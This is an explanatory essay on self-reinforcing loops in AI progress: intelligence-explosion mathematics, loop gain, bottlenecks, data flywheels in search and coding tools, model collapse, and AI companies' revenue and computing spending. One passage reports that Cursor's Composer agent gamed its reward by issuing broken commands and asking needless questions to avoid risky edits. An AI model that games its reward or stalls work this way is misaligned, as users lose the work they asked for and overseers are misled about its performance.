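# Positive feedback loops in AI development and whether their takeoff can be predicted

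## What a feedback loop is and when it runs away

In a feedback loop, a system's output contributes to its further growth. Engineers call a loop "positive" when it reinforces itself, whether or not the result is good. In a savings account, for example, the bank adds interest to the balance, and that interest then earns interest too.

AI development contains at least five positive feedback loops. People who use an AI product leave data that its maker can use to improve it, and the better product draws more users. Sales of AI services pay for more computing power, which is used to train better models to sell. AI systems write code and run experiments for the people building the next AI systems. AI helps engineers design and make better chips, which run stronger AI. Skilled researchers gather in a few companies and cities, and their presence attracts more.

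In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good argued that a loop of this kind would run away. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design even better ones. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion,'" and that human intelligence would be left far behind.

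Good's premises are hard to fault, but an explosion does not "unquestionably" follow from them, because they don't specify how much better each machine is than the last. Suppose the first machine adds one unit of ability, its successor half a unit, the next a quarter, and so on. Every generation designs a better one, but the total gain never reaches two units. To get an explosion, Good needed another premise about how large each gain is and how long it takes. The closest the 1965 paper comes is a guess that if someone could build a machine of ordinary human intellect, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one at double the cost.

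### Why a loop need not accelerate

Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, illustrates the missing premise with a small example in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025). An economy has 200 units of input and produces 20 units of output. It reinvests a tenth of that output, 2 units, so its inputs grow by 1 per cent.

When inputs reach 400, 1 per cent growth requires 4 more units. Since a tenth of output goes back in, the economy has to produce 40 units to keep growing at its old rate. At that level of output, the loop is working but growth doesn't accelerate. If the economy produces 80 units instead, 8 go back in and growth rises to 2 per cent. If 800 units of input then yield 320 of output, growth reaches 4 per cent. But if 400 units of input had yielded only 30, growth would have dropped to 0.75 per cent, with the loop still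 running.

Growth therefore speeds up if output doubles more than once each time input doubles. Human population met this condition for a long time, because more people grew more food and also thought of better ways to grow it. By Forethought's rounded figures, population took 1,100 years to double from 200 million at the start of the Common Era. The next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years, bringing the population to about 6.4 billion in 2000. The growth rate peaked in the 1960s and has fallen a long way since.

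### Elasticity and loop gain

Economists measure this responsiveness with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a 1 per cent change in one input, with other inputs held fixed. If 1 per cent more researchers make discoveries arrive 0.5 per cent faster, the elasticity is 0.5. If it stays constant, doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace of discovery by about 1.4.

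Most loops have several steps, and each step has its own elasticity. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) represents AI research as a set of arrows. One arrow runs from algorithmic efficiency to capability. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability. Another arrow runs from capability back to the pace of algorithmic improvement, because more capable models help with research.

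The strength of the whole loop is the product of the elasticities along it. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 per cent more efficiency gives 1.2 per cent more capability, and each 1 per cent of capability speeds up improvement by 0.5 per cent. A 1 per cent gain in efficiency then makes improvement 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6 per cent faster. Because the elasticities multiply, a single link with an elasticity of zero breaks the loop, however strong the others are.

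Whether 0.6 is a lot depends on how quickly the work gets harder. For efficiency to keep growing at a steady percentage rate, every 1 per cent added to the stock has to bring 1 per cent more improvement per year. Some of this may come directly, since old techniques can help in finding new ones. If the direct effect supplies 0.2, capability must supply the remaining 0.8, but it supplies only 0.6. The ratio, 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75, is the loop gain, which is the strength of the loop after allowing for rising difficulty. When the gain is below 1, growth slows unless other inputs grow. If models became more useful in research, so that the 0.5 rose to 0.8, the loop's strength would be 0.96 and its gain 1.2, and growth would speed up by itself.

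Cunningham and colleagues call that condition self-sustaining acceleration, and they define it with outside inputs, such as human researchers and computing power, held fixed. In real AI development those inputs have been growing very fast, so progress can accelerate simply because companies spend more each year, even when the loop gain is well under 1. The economists' rough calibration puts the loop gain for AI research in that range, though rising.

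### Three regimes of growth

The standard mathematics compresses all this into one equation, which Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, takes as a starting point:

dA/dt = k × A^r

Here A is the level of the technology, dA/dt is the amount by which it improves per unit of time, k is a constant that sets the pace, and r is the total elasticity of improvement with respect to A. In the invented example r is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 before the models become more useful and 0.2 + 0.96 = 1.16 afterwards. So r and the loop gain are different numbers, but they pass 1 together. (Forethought also uses the letter r, for the number of times output doubles per doubling of cumulative input. That number too has its threshold at 1.)

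Under this equation, each doubling of A takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. The table sets the first doubling at twelve months in every column, so the later doubling times depend only on r.

| Months needed | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second doubling | 17 | 12 | 8.5 |
| Third doubling | 24 | 12 | 6 |
| Fourth doubling | 34 | 12 | 4.2 |
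| Fifth doubling | 48 | 12 | 3 |
| All of the first five (32-fold) | 135 | 60 | 34 |
| All of the first ten (1,024-fold) | 898 | 120 | 40 |

With r below 1, growth never stops, but each doubling takes longer than the last; at r = 0.5 the technology grows as the square of time, and ten doublings take 75 years. With r at exactly 1, growth is exponential. With r above 1, the doublings speed up so quickly that A passes every finite level before a definite date, about 41 months in for the right-hand column. Mathematicians call this a singularity, or a vertical asymptote. Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects a real quantity to become infinite; the equation would stop fitting before then, though the quantity could still rise enormously first.

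Steady exponential growth is common in the history of technology, even though in this scheme it requires r to equal exactly 1. The economist Charles Jones suggested in 1995 that exponential growth in the number of people available to do research had offset diminishing returns to research. We can therefore infer very little about the loop gain from a straight line on a logarithmic chart, which may come from a loop with a gain of 1 or from a much weaker loop with a growing budget.

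### What holds a loop back

Jones's model separates two effects that make research harder. In Ord's notation, the pace of improvement is proportional to L^λ × A^(1−β), where L is the number of researchers. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's efforts. The exponent β is above zero when researchers find the easy ideas first and later ones take more work. This second effect is what people usually mean by diminishing returns. If L is fixed, growth is slower than exponential for any positive β.

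If AI replaces the human researchers, the quantity of AI labour is computing power multiplied by A, the efficiency with which AI uses it. A therefore enters the equation a second time, and its exponent, r, becomes 1 + λ − β. Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β, meaning that the added labour speeds up progress more than rising difficulty slows it down. With λ at 0.6, r is 0.8 if β is 0.8, and 1.1 if β is 0.5. So growth can run away despite diminishing returns, provided they are mild enough. Ord points out that the model includes more AI labour but not smarter AI labour, which makes it something of a lower bound.

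Outside AI, the direct effect of past discoveries has been too weak to sustain growth on its own. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence from industries ranging from agriculture to semiconductors that the elasticity is well below 1, so steady progress has required ever more research effort. Good's machines would also need ever more effort to keep progress steady, but they would supply it themselves.

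Bottlenecks differ from diminishing returns, and they can stop a loop that looked self-sustaining. Suppose a training process has two parts that each use 50 units of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. A tenfold improvement to that part cuts the total from 100 units to 55, and a hundredfold improvement cuts it to 50.5. No improvement to that part can bring the total below 50. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", in which the condition for self-sustaining acceleration holds for a while and then fails. A low ceiling on performance has the same effect. Code that already gets 50 per cent of the possible performance out of a chip can improve by at most a factor of two.

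The bottleneck can also be an input. Research needs experimental compute (computing power spent on trials) as well as ideas, and models need data as well as algorithms. If these inputs are complements, meaning that more of one is of little use without more of the other, then adding many AI researchers will eventually leave them waiting for compute. The extent to which AI capability can substitute for experiments is one of the main disputes about AI research.

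Ord calls the time that one trip around the loop takes the generation time. The equation above treats feedback as continuous, but in AI a model has to exist before it can help build its successor. Ord compares this to a microphone 30 metres from its loudspeaker. The howl rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, because the sound has to cross the room before the microphone can pick it up again. In AI the steps may last months or years.

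If every trip around the loop takes at least six months, a true singularity cannot happen however large the gains are, because only a finite number of trips fits into any finite period and each adds a finite amount. A singularity requires trips that shorten towards zero fast enough for infinitely many of them to fit into a finite period. Trips lasting a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on shorten too slowly, because their lengths add up to an unlimited stretch of time. If the first trip takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, they are all over within two years. Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, described a case of this kind in 1985. In his example, AI does the work of doubling computer speed, and the first doubling takes two years. The AI then runs twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months, and the series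 reaches infinite speed after four years.

Ord thinks generation times are highly unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades, and improving the main training run takes months. An AI system can rewrite the software wrapped around it in seconds, but that software is a small part of what makes AI better at research. On this view, growth could plausibly start as an exponential at human speed, accelerate as the loop gets shorter, settle into a faster exponential once the loop can't get any shorter, and finally flatten. Even without a singularity, a tenfold speed-up that left the shape of the curve unchanged would fit a decade of progress into each year.

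### Putting a number on capability

Algorithmic efficiency can be measured by the computing power saved, but capability has no natural unit. Cunningham and colleagues measure it with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI. The index uses a method that Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* to place models on one scale even when they were tested on different benchmarks. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index now combines 41 benchmarks.

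The technique comes from educational testing. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out, every model gets a capability, and every benchmark gets a difficulty and a slope. The expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. The slope measures how sharply scores rise with capability. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, have the same difficulty, 145.4. A rise in capability from 140 to 150 on the index should raise a model's score from 39 to 59 per cent on WeirdML, and from 25 to 72 per cent on ARC-AGI, which has the steeper slope. A statistical fit estimates capability, difficulty and slope together from the scores, without using release dates or computing power.

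The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150, and there is no maximum. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. Astra scores 170 on mathematics alone, but on software engineering it scores 164 to Fable's 167, so the overall score doesn't show that the ranking depends on the subject. A high score also doesn't guarantee that a model can do useful work, which is a serious limitation when the feedback loop runs through research work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models, including the two at the top of the index, on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

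Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* places a break in the index's trend in April 2024, after which the best score rose 90 per cent faster than before. The date roughly matches the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and a growing emphasis on reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. A new method and bigger budgets can speed up progress without any self-sustaining loop.

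A deeper difficulty is that the vertical axis may not have equal intervals. Epoch intends a ten-point gain to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but the forum essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no existing measure has equal intervals like those of the Celsius scale, where one degree is always the same amount of heating. Whether growth looks linear or exponential therefore depends on the scale. When the index came out, five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the length of task that models could complete, as measured by the evaluation group METR, so linear progress on the index was exponential progress in task length. Ord illustrates this with chess ratings, which are logarithms of a player's odds of winning, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in odds.

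In principle, loop gain does not depend on the scale used to measure capability, whereas the bend in a chart does. Cunningham and colleagues define capability as e raised to the power of the ECI score, but they could equally have used the square of that quantity. Squaring would double the elasticity of capability with respect to algorithms and halve the elasticity of research with respect to capability. Their product, the loop gain, would stay the same, and so would the threshold at which the loop runs away. Calculating loop gain requires measuring both elasticities, while a chart requires only test scores.

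### Five separate predictions

A takeoff is a period in which AI progress speeds up sharply because AI is driving its own development. People who ask whether a takeoff is predictable may be asking any of five questions, and a measurement that helps answer one can be useless for another.

One question is whether a loop will cross the threshold at all. In principle, we can investigate this by estimating the loop gain before anything dramatic has happened, but the estimate holds only near the levels measured. Ord shows that, without strong assumptions about the form of the equation, measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor exclude an explosion, because the outcome also depends on what happens at levels nobody has reached yet. Evidence about whether a loop will explode includes whether its elasticity is above 1, whether that elasticity is rising or falling, and how much shorter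 the loop could still get.

Whether a loop runs away depends on its gain, but how fast it grows depends mostly on its generation time, which is how long one cycle takes. Two loops with a gain of 1.2 both run away, but one that takes a week per cycle grows far faster than one that takes two years. Progress can also speed up without a runaway, since a loop with a gain below 1 can still multiply the pace of research for some years before it fades.

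To predict the date of takeoff, a forecaster needs to know the present gain, its trend, the generation time and the growth of every outside input. Near the threshold, small errors in these can change the predicted date by years.

These measurements are least useful for estimating the ceiling on growth. The equation with A^r has no ceiling for any r above zero, so an estimate of r can't provide one. Adding a limit K to exponential growth gives dA/dt = kA − kA²/K, which produces an S-curve. When A is a hundredth of K, the second term lowers the growth rate by 1 per cent, far too little to notice in noisy data. Estimates of the ceiling have to come from other evidence, such as the physics of chips or the amount of training data in existence.

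A runaway loop can turn a small lead into a commanding one, a danger that both Ord and Cunningham and colleagues raise. If a company's progress follows the right-hand column of the table and a rival is on the same path six months behind, the rival starts at about 76 per cent of the leader's level. After the leader's fifth doubling it has 30 per cent, though it is still only six months behind. With r at 1 the rival stays at 71 per cent throughout, and with r at 0.5 it climbs from 63 to 93 per cent. These figures assume that the rival learns nothing from the leader. In practice, staff change jobs, papers circulate and competitors copy released products, so forecasting the winner requires measuring how fast discoveries leak as well as the gain.

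## User data that improves the product

In the most familiar of the five loops, customers' clicks, acceptances and corrections become training data that improves the product. Businesspeople call this a data flywheel. *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2020) gives the example of Google Maps, where having more drivers on the app improves its traffic predictions, which attracts more drivers.

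Any link in this loop can fail. Use has to leave a record that carries information about quality. A programmer who rejects a suggested line of code gives the company evidence about the suggestion, but someone who closes a chat window may be satisfied or may have given up. The record also has to contain something the model hasn't already learned from earlier records, which gets harder as similar data pile up. The error in an average, for instance, shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so halving it takes four times the data. Finally, people have to notice the improvement and be willing to switch to the product.

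### Computing the gain

Take an imaginary search engine whose users click the top result in 24 per cent of searches. Each doubling of its data adds half a percentage point to that figure. An extra 1 per cent of data then adds about 0.007 of a point, which is 0.03 per cent of 24, so the elasticity of quality with respect to data is 0.03. Suppose users respond quite strongly, with 1 per cent better quality bringing 2 per cent more searches, and that 1 per cent more searches bring in 1 per cent more data a month. The strength of the loop is 0.03 × 2 × 1 = 0.06. If D is the stock of data, it grows according to

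dD/dt = k × D^0.06

This is the growth equation from the previous section with r = 0.06. Old data speed up the collection of new data only by improving quality, so 0.06 is also the loop gain. With this feedback, each doubling of the data takes 1.9 times as long as the one before, compared with twice as long without feedback.

The gain would reach 1 only if a 1 per cent improvement in quality brought in 33 per cent more searches. The gain also falls as data accumulate. After ten more doublings of the data, the click rate is 29 per cent, so another half-point is a smaller proportional improvement, and the gain has fallen to 0.05.

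A weak loop still slightly amplifies other changes. If old data go stale, so that the amount of useful data stays proportional to use, an advertising campaign that initially raises searches by 10 per cent eventually raises them by about 10.6 per cent.

### What search engines show

Search is the best-studied case because every search leaves a query and usually a click. But popular queries are often easy ones, such as the name of a website, so simply comparing popular queries with rare ones exaggerates the value of data.

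*How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with Cliqz, a small search engine in Munich. In April 2020 Cliqz ran the same algorithm on twelve different amounts of its own click data, from 0.1 per cent to all of it. The researchers drew 5,000 queries from five bands of popularity, and people rated the results for about 500 of them without knowing which engine had produced each list. For popular queries, quality stopped rising at about 20 per cent of Cliqz's data and was similar to Google's. For rare queries, which came up about once a week, quality was much lower and was still rising when Cliqz used all its data.

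Rare queries made up 74 per cent of the traffic. So the returns to more data can fall quickly on each query while the engine as a whole still benefits from more, since it has little data on most of the searches it handles. The experiment may understate the value of data, because Cliqz didn't retrain its algorithm on the smaller amounts.

Bing is much larger than Cliqz was, and it seems to have little left to gain from more user data. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) tracked 43,991 new Bing queries for a year as searches for them accumulated. The click-through rate on the top result rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of searches. Based on that relationship, access to Google's data would raise Bing's click-through rate from 23.5 to 24.8 per cent.

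Studies of other search logs found effects of a similar size. *Scale Effects in Web Search* (He, Kannan and colleagues, 2017) also used previously unseen queries, and found a gain of about 2 percentage points between 300 and 1,900 searches, where the Bing curve implies 1.5. *Complementarities in learning from data* (Schäfer and Sapi, 2023) found a gain of 3 to 5 points on Yahoo between the first search and the 5,000th, where the Bing curve implies 6.1. It also found that an engine learns more efficiently across users when it has more data on each of them, so counting searches alone may understate a large engine's advantage.

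The weakest step in this feedback loop was users' response to changes in quality. Allcott and colleagues ran a field experiment with 2,354 people and paid some Google users $10 to switch to Bing for two weeks. For part of this group, a browser extension reversed the order of Bing's results. These users rated Bing's quality lower, but Bing's share of their later searches fell by only 3.4 percentage points. The standard error was 2.9, so the true effect could be zero or as much as 9 points.

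When the economists combined the two links, feedback from data added only about 1 per cent to the effect of any other change in market share, a loop gain of roughly 0.01 in the terms of the example above. Giving Bing all of Google's click data left Google's share unchanged after rounding. Allcott and colleagues consider this analysis more speculative than their experiment because it extrapolates from new queries to common ones, but the feedback stays small even with the strongest user response consistent with their data.

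Whether people had tried Bing mattered far more. Of the Google users who switched for the $10, a third stayed with Bing when they could choose freely two weeks later. Among Google users who were simply asked to choose, 1.2 per cent switched. A forecaster asking whether Bing could now catch up with Google would learn more from browser defaults than from the data curve. User data may have mattered more when Google first got ahead. Klein and colleagues write that Google originally ranked pages by the links between them and began using click logs only in 2001. They credit that change with making Google the market leader by 2003.

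### Assistants that learn from rejection

Coding assistants have the same loop, but each cycle is much shorter. The code editor Cursor has a feature called Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes how the company trains Tab on which suggestions users accept and reject. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above 25 per cent. Training therefore pushes the model to show a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is above that threshold.

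The method requires reactions to the current version of the model, since reactions to an older version don't describe what the new one does. Cursor therefore releases a version, collects users' reactions and takes the next training step, all within 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions per opportunity therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), and users gained mainly by seeing fewer bad suggestions.

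Cursor also trains Composer, its agent for larger coding tasks, on live use and produces a new version every five hours. According to daily.dev's *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a summary of the company's account, the agent's edits survived 2.28 per cent more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent. Composer also learned to game its reward by issuing broken commands to avoid negative scores and asking needless questions to put off risky edits. Until engineers corrected the reward, more user data would have strengthened these habits along with the improvements.

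GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports a 12 per cent higher acceptance rate for a new model behind its Copilot assistant. GitHub credits developer feedback, but engineers can use feedback without training a model on it, so this is weaker evidence for the loop. The two-hour cycle determines only how fast the loop runs. Calculating the loop's gain also requires knowing how many more users a better assistant attracts, which none of the coding figures cover.

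The value of extra data may follow a different curve for driverless cars. In *Is knowledge power?*, Hagiu and Wright point out that data can add little accuracy but much economic value. A moderate amount of driving may get a system to 90 per cent accuracy, with far more needed for 99 per cent and more again for 99.99. Each extra mile adds less accuracy, but the last gains are worth the most because they make the car safe enough to sell. Rare events such as dust storms then keep extra miles valuable for a long time. Hagiu and Wright don't measure this curve, but their argument is a reason not to assume that the findings on search engines apply to cars.

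### When data protect a leader

A feedback loop too weak to cause runaway growth could still decide which company wins a market. In Hagiu and Wright's model, an incumbent and an entrant set new prices each period. Each product's value to customers starts at a base level and rises with the number of past customers, up to a limit. Winning customers now improves a company's product later, so either company may sell below cost to learn from them. The market goes to the company that would create more value over all future periods, with later periods counting for less.

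Suppose the two products are otherwise equal. The incumbent's data add $10 a period to what a customer would pay, and more data would add nothing. The entrant has no data, but its algorithm is better, so one period's data would add $12 a period from then on. If the companies value each period at 90 per cent of the one before, the entrant's learning is worth an average of 0.9 × 12 = $10.80 a period, and the entrant wins by selling cheaply at first. If they value each period at only 80 per cent of the one before, the average is $9.60 and the incumbent keeps the market. If the same amount of data improves both products equally, the company with more data stays ahead unless its rival's basic product is sufficiently better.

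Forecasting the winner therefore requires knowing both companies' learning curves, not just how much data each has now. Hagiu and Wright add several practical conditions that affect the advantage from user data. The Nest thermostat learned its owners' habits quickly, but so did competing thermostats. Rivals can copy a visible software feature without the data behind it. Learning about one customer helps keep that customer but doesn't help attract others unless the lessons carry over to them.

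Klein and colleagues describe a gloomier model by Prüfer and Schottmüller, in which data make innovation cheaper. If a small company launches something better, the dominant one can imitate it quickly and at lower cost. Investors foresee this and don't fund the challenger. The two models differ in whether an entrant can keep a better way of learning to itself long enough to profit from it.

Much of the training data for generative AI is free or for sale. *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, a 2025 policy paper from the Mercatus Center, concludes from this that access to data is not currently a barrier to entry. The argument is weaker for live feedback like Cursor's, because a rival needs reactions to its own model and couldn't get them by buying Cursor's records.

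### Data as the engine and as the bottleneck

Forecasters usually divide AI progress into growth in computing power and "algorithmic progress", which in practice means everything else. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge (2025) argues that much of the remainder is better data. Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same architecture and training set-up as Meta's older Llama 2 but vastly outperforms it. Millidge attributes nearly all of the difference to larger datasets that resemble the tasks people use to test models. AI companies pay doctors and other experts to write such material, and by Millidge's figures two of the suppliers, Scale AI and Surge AI, each take in around $1 billion. Epoch AI also concedes, in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, that "algorithmic progress" is a bit of a misnomer.

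Millidge argued mainly from experience, and proposed testing the claim by training old and new model designs on old and new data with computing power fixed. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports an experiment close to this. It paired seven public training recipes with seven public text collections, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. At the largest computing budget, the newest text cut the computing power needed for a given test score 12.0-fold, and the newest recipe cut it 3.7-fold. These gains overlap, since changing both at once cut it only about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year, rather than the 44-fold expected if the gains multiplied.

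The experiment used very small models and fairly easy tests. Large models have the capacity to absorb mediocre text, so careful selection may help them less. The experiment also doesn't test whether new designs keep very large training runs from breaking down, which may be their main contribution. It supports Millidge's view for small-scale pretraining (the first stage, in which a model learns from a mass of text) but doesn't settle whether that view holds for frontier models.

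Little of this data comes from customers. Companies select it from the web, buy it from experts or generate it, so even if Millidge is right, that doesn't make the user flywheel stronger. Revenue pays for data, and research agents can build and test datasets, so data is tied more closely to the revenue and research loops than to the user flywheel.

If better data produced most of the improvement, the supply of better data could run short. Most of the text datasets in the experiment were different selections from the same web archive, and better selection can improve a dataset only so much. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, a data shortage would also weaken the AI-research loop, because each gain in algorithmic efficiency would yield less capability.

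By contrast, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) argues that most algorithmic progress is "data-augmenting", meaning that new methods get more out of each piece of text. If so, the supply of data would not limit progress. Ho and colleagues based this on a statistical model fitted to more than 200 language models, but Millidge objects that such a fit can credit algorithms with gains that came from better text. The small-scale experiment, which changed the recipes but kept the text the same, found a 1.24-fold improvement a year, so methods do improve on fixed data, but slowly at that scale. Forecasting the ceiling depends on repeating that comparison with large models.

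### Models trained on their own output

Companies can also have models write training data, but this loop may make successive models worse, which researchers call model collapse. A small statistical example shows how. Suppose someone records the average and variance (a measure of spread) of 100 measurements from a population, generates 100 new values from those two numbers, discards the originals, and repeats the process. Each time, the variance calculated around the sample's own average is expected to be 1 per cent too low, because the sample's values lie closer to that average than to the true one. After 100 rounds, the expected variance is 0.99^100, or 37 per cent of the original. Similarly, a rare word or fact missing from one model's output is also missing from its successor's training data.

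If each round is instead fitted to the original measurements and all later batches together, the hundredth batch is only a hundredth of the total, so its errors have little effect. The expected loss in each round shrinks with the square of the round number, and the losses add up to less than 2 per cent however long the process runs. In this example, collapse comes from discarding the real data, not from using generated data as such.

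Generated data can improve a model if the filter uses information from outside the model. Running a program shows whether generated code works, and a proof checker can reject an invalid proof. Cursor trains Tab on the model's own suggestions, but programmers add new information by accepting or rejecting each one. Millidge attributes part of Qwen3's advantage over Llama 2 to synthetic mathematics and code, which suggests that generated data is not always harmful.

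Unlabelled machine text on the open web is harder to deal with, because a company can't easily tell how much of the text it collects was written by people. If the human-written share falls far enough, wider use of AI makes the next dataset worse, and the elasticity of quality with respect to data turns negative.

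## Revenue spent on more computing power

Companies get user data as a by-product of use, but they have to buy computing power, partly with revenue from earlier models. Investors can also pay for the chips before that revenue exists.

*How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an article from the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, describes two ways in which chips produce revenue. Doubling the computing power for inference (running a finished model for customers) lets a company run twice as many copies and earn up to twice as much. Doubling the computing power for training also makes each copy better, so it can earn more. 80,000 Hours considers the evidence stronger for this revenue loop than for the loop through AI research, but expects the revenue loop to take 5 to 20 years to transform the economy.

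Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, which means it doubles every seven months. This growth alone doesn't show whether revenue from earlier chips is paying for the new ones.

### What the leading companies earn and spend

The best financial accounts come from Anthropic, the maker of Claude, which had to publish them before selling shares to the public. Its revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, growing roughly tenfold each year, according to *AI*, a newsletter post on the share prospectus (Parekh, 2026). Revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026).

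Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144 per cent in the second quarter to 47 per cent in the third (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Even the slower rate, if it continued, would multiply revenue about 4.6 times in a year.

The table compares Anthropic's revenue with its spending on computing and infrastructure. The figures for 2025 and the second quarter of 2026 come from Parekh and from growth rates in *Anthropic更新招股书* (吕, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The report also gives the latest quarter's computing and infrastructure bill.

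| Quarter | Revenue ($bn) | Computing costs ($bn) | Computing cost per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 2025 | 0.4 | 0.9 | $2.51 |
| Third, 2025 | 1.4 | 2.0 | $1.48 |
| Second, 2026 | 11.6 | 5.6 | $0.48 |
| Third, 2026 | 17.0 | 9.9 | $0.58 |

In early 2025 investors were covering most of Anthropic's computing bill. By mid-2026 sales were twice the bill, and the company made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, followed by an operating loss of $567 million in the third. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company attributing the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing power rented at short notice and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations.

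OpenAI is still private, so its revenue figures come from leaks. They are usually "run rates", meaning a recent period's revenue scaled up to a year. In August 2026 its run rate was just over $40 billion, according to a *Financial Times* story summarised in *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Willison, 2026). At the end of November it was about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20 per cent below the company's expectations, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026).

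*OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) puts OpenAI's operating loss for the latest quarter at $13.5 billion. At a $50 billion run rate, the company's quarterly revenue is $12.5 billion, so its costs are more than $2 for each dollar of revenue. OpenAI is therefore about as dependent on investors as Anthropic was in 2025.

### Money earned and money raised

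Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion in cash in the first half of 2026. Parekh reports that the company raised $110.8 billion from financing over the same six months, 28 times as much. The financing included a $65 billion round in May that valued the company at $965 billion. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March at a valuation of $852 billion, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

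Anthropic then sold shares to the public on 19 November. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) reports that it sold 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion, the largest offering on record. The shares closed that day at $97.17, which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. The sale raised more than a year's revenue at Anthropic's third-quarter pace in exchange for about 5 per cent of the company.

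Investors' expectations can let a company buy computing power faster than its sales alone would allow. If investors value the company at 25 times its annual revenue, an extra $1 billion of annual revenue adds $25 billion to its value. Selling shares worth a twentieth of that increase raises $1.25 billion for chips. If the multiple halves, selling the same number of shares raises half as much, even if the business hasn't changed.

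Investor sentiment can change much faster than revenue. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before trading began, proposed selling 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, or about $61 billion at the midpoint. The final offering was a third larger. By contrast, 吕 reports that OpenAI cut the target for its next round from $30 billion to $20 billion, and the valuation it sought from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion. In early December it was still struggling to complete the round.

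A failed funding round would not stop OpenAI at once. A source told Forlini that the company had $130 billion on its balance sheet, enough for nearly three years at the $45 billion it expects to burn in 2026. But OpenAI's problems also affect its suppliers. On the day the news of flat revenue circulated, shares in CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, fell 12 per cent. Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, fell 8 per cent, though a hostile Senate hearing for its chief executive the day before had also unsettled investors.

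Long contracts for computing power make a slowdown in sales more dangerous for the buyer. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counts $630 billion of computing deals in the first version of the prospectus, 70 per cent of which Anthropic cannot cancel. If revenue stalled, Anthropic would still receive and have to pay for the chips under those contracts, so its computing power would keep growing for a while.

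### A rough loop gain

Call a company's computing power T, its yearly revenue R, the share of revenue it spends on additional computing power s, and the price of a unit of computing power p. Ignoring chips that wear out,

dT/dt = s × R / p

If revenue is proportional to T^g while s and p stay constant, then g is the loop gain. The values of s and p affect only the pace, so a company that always reinvests a quarter of its revenue has the same gain as one that always reinvests half, but grows half as fast. Investors' money works like a temporary increase in s, which can then exceed 1.

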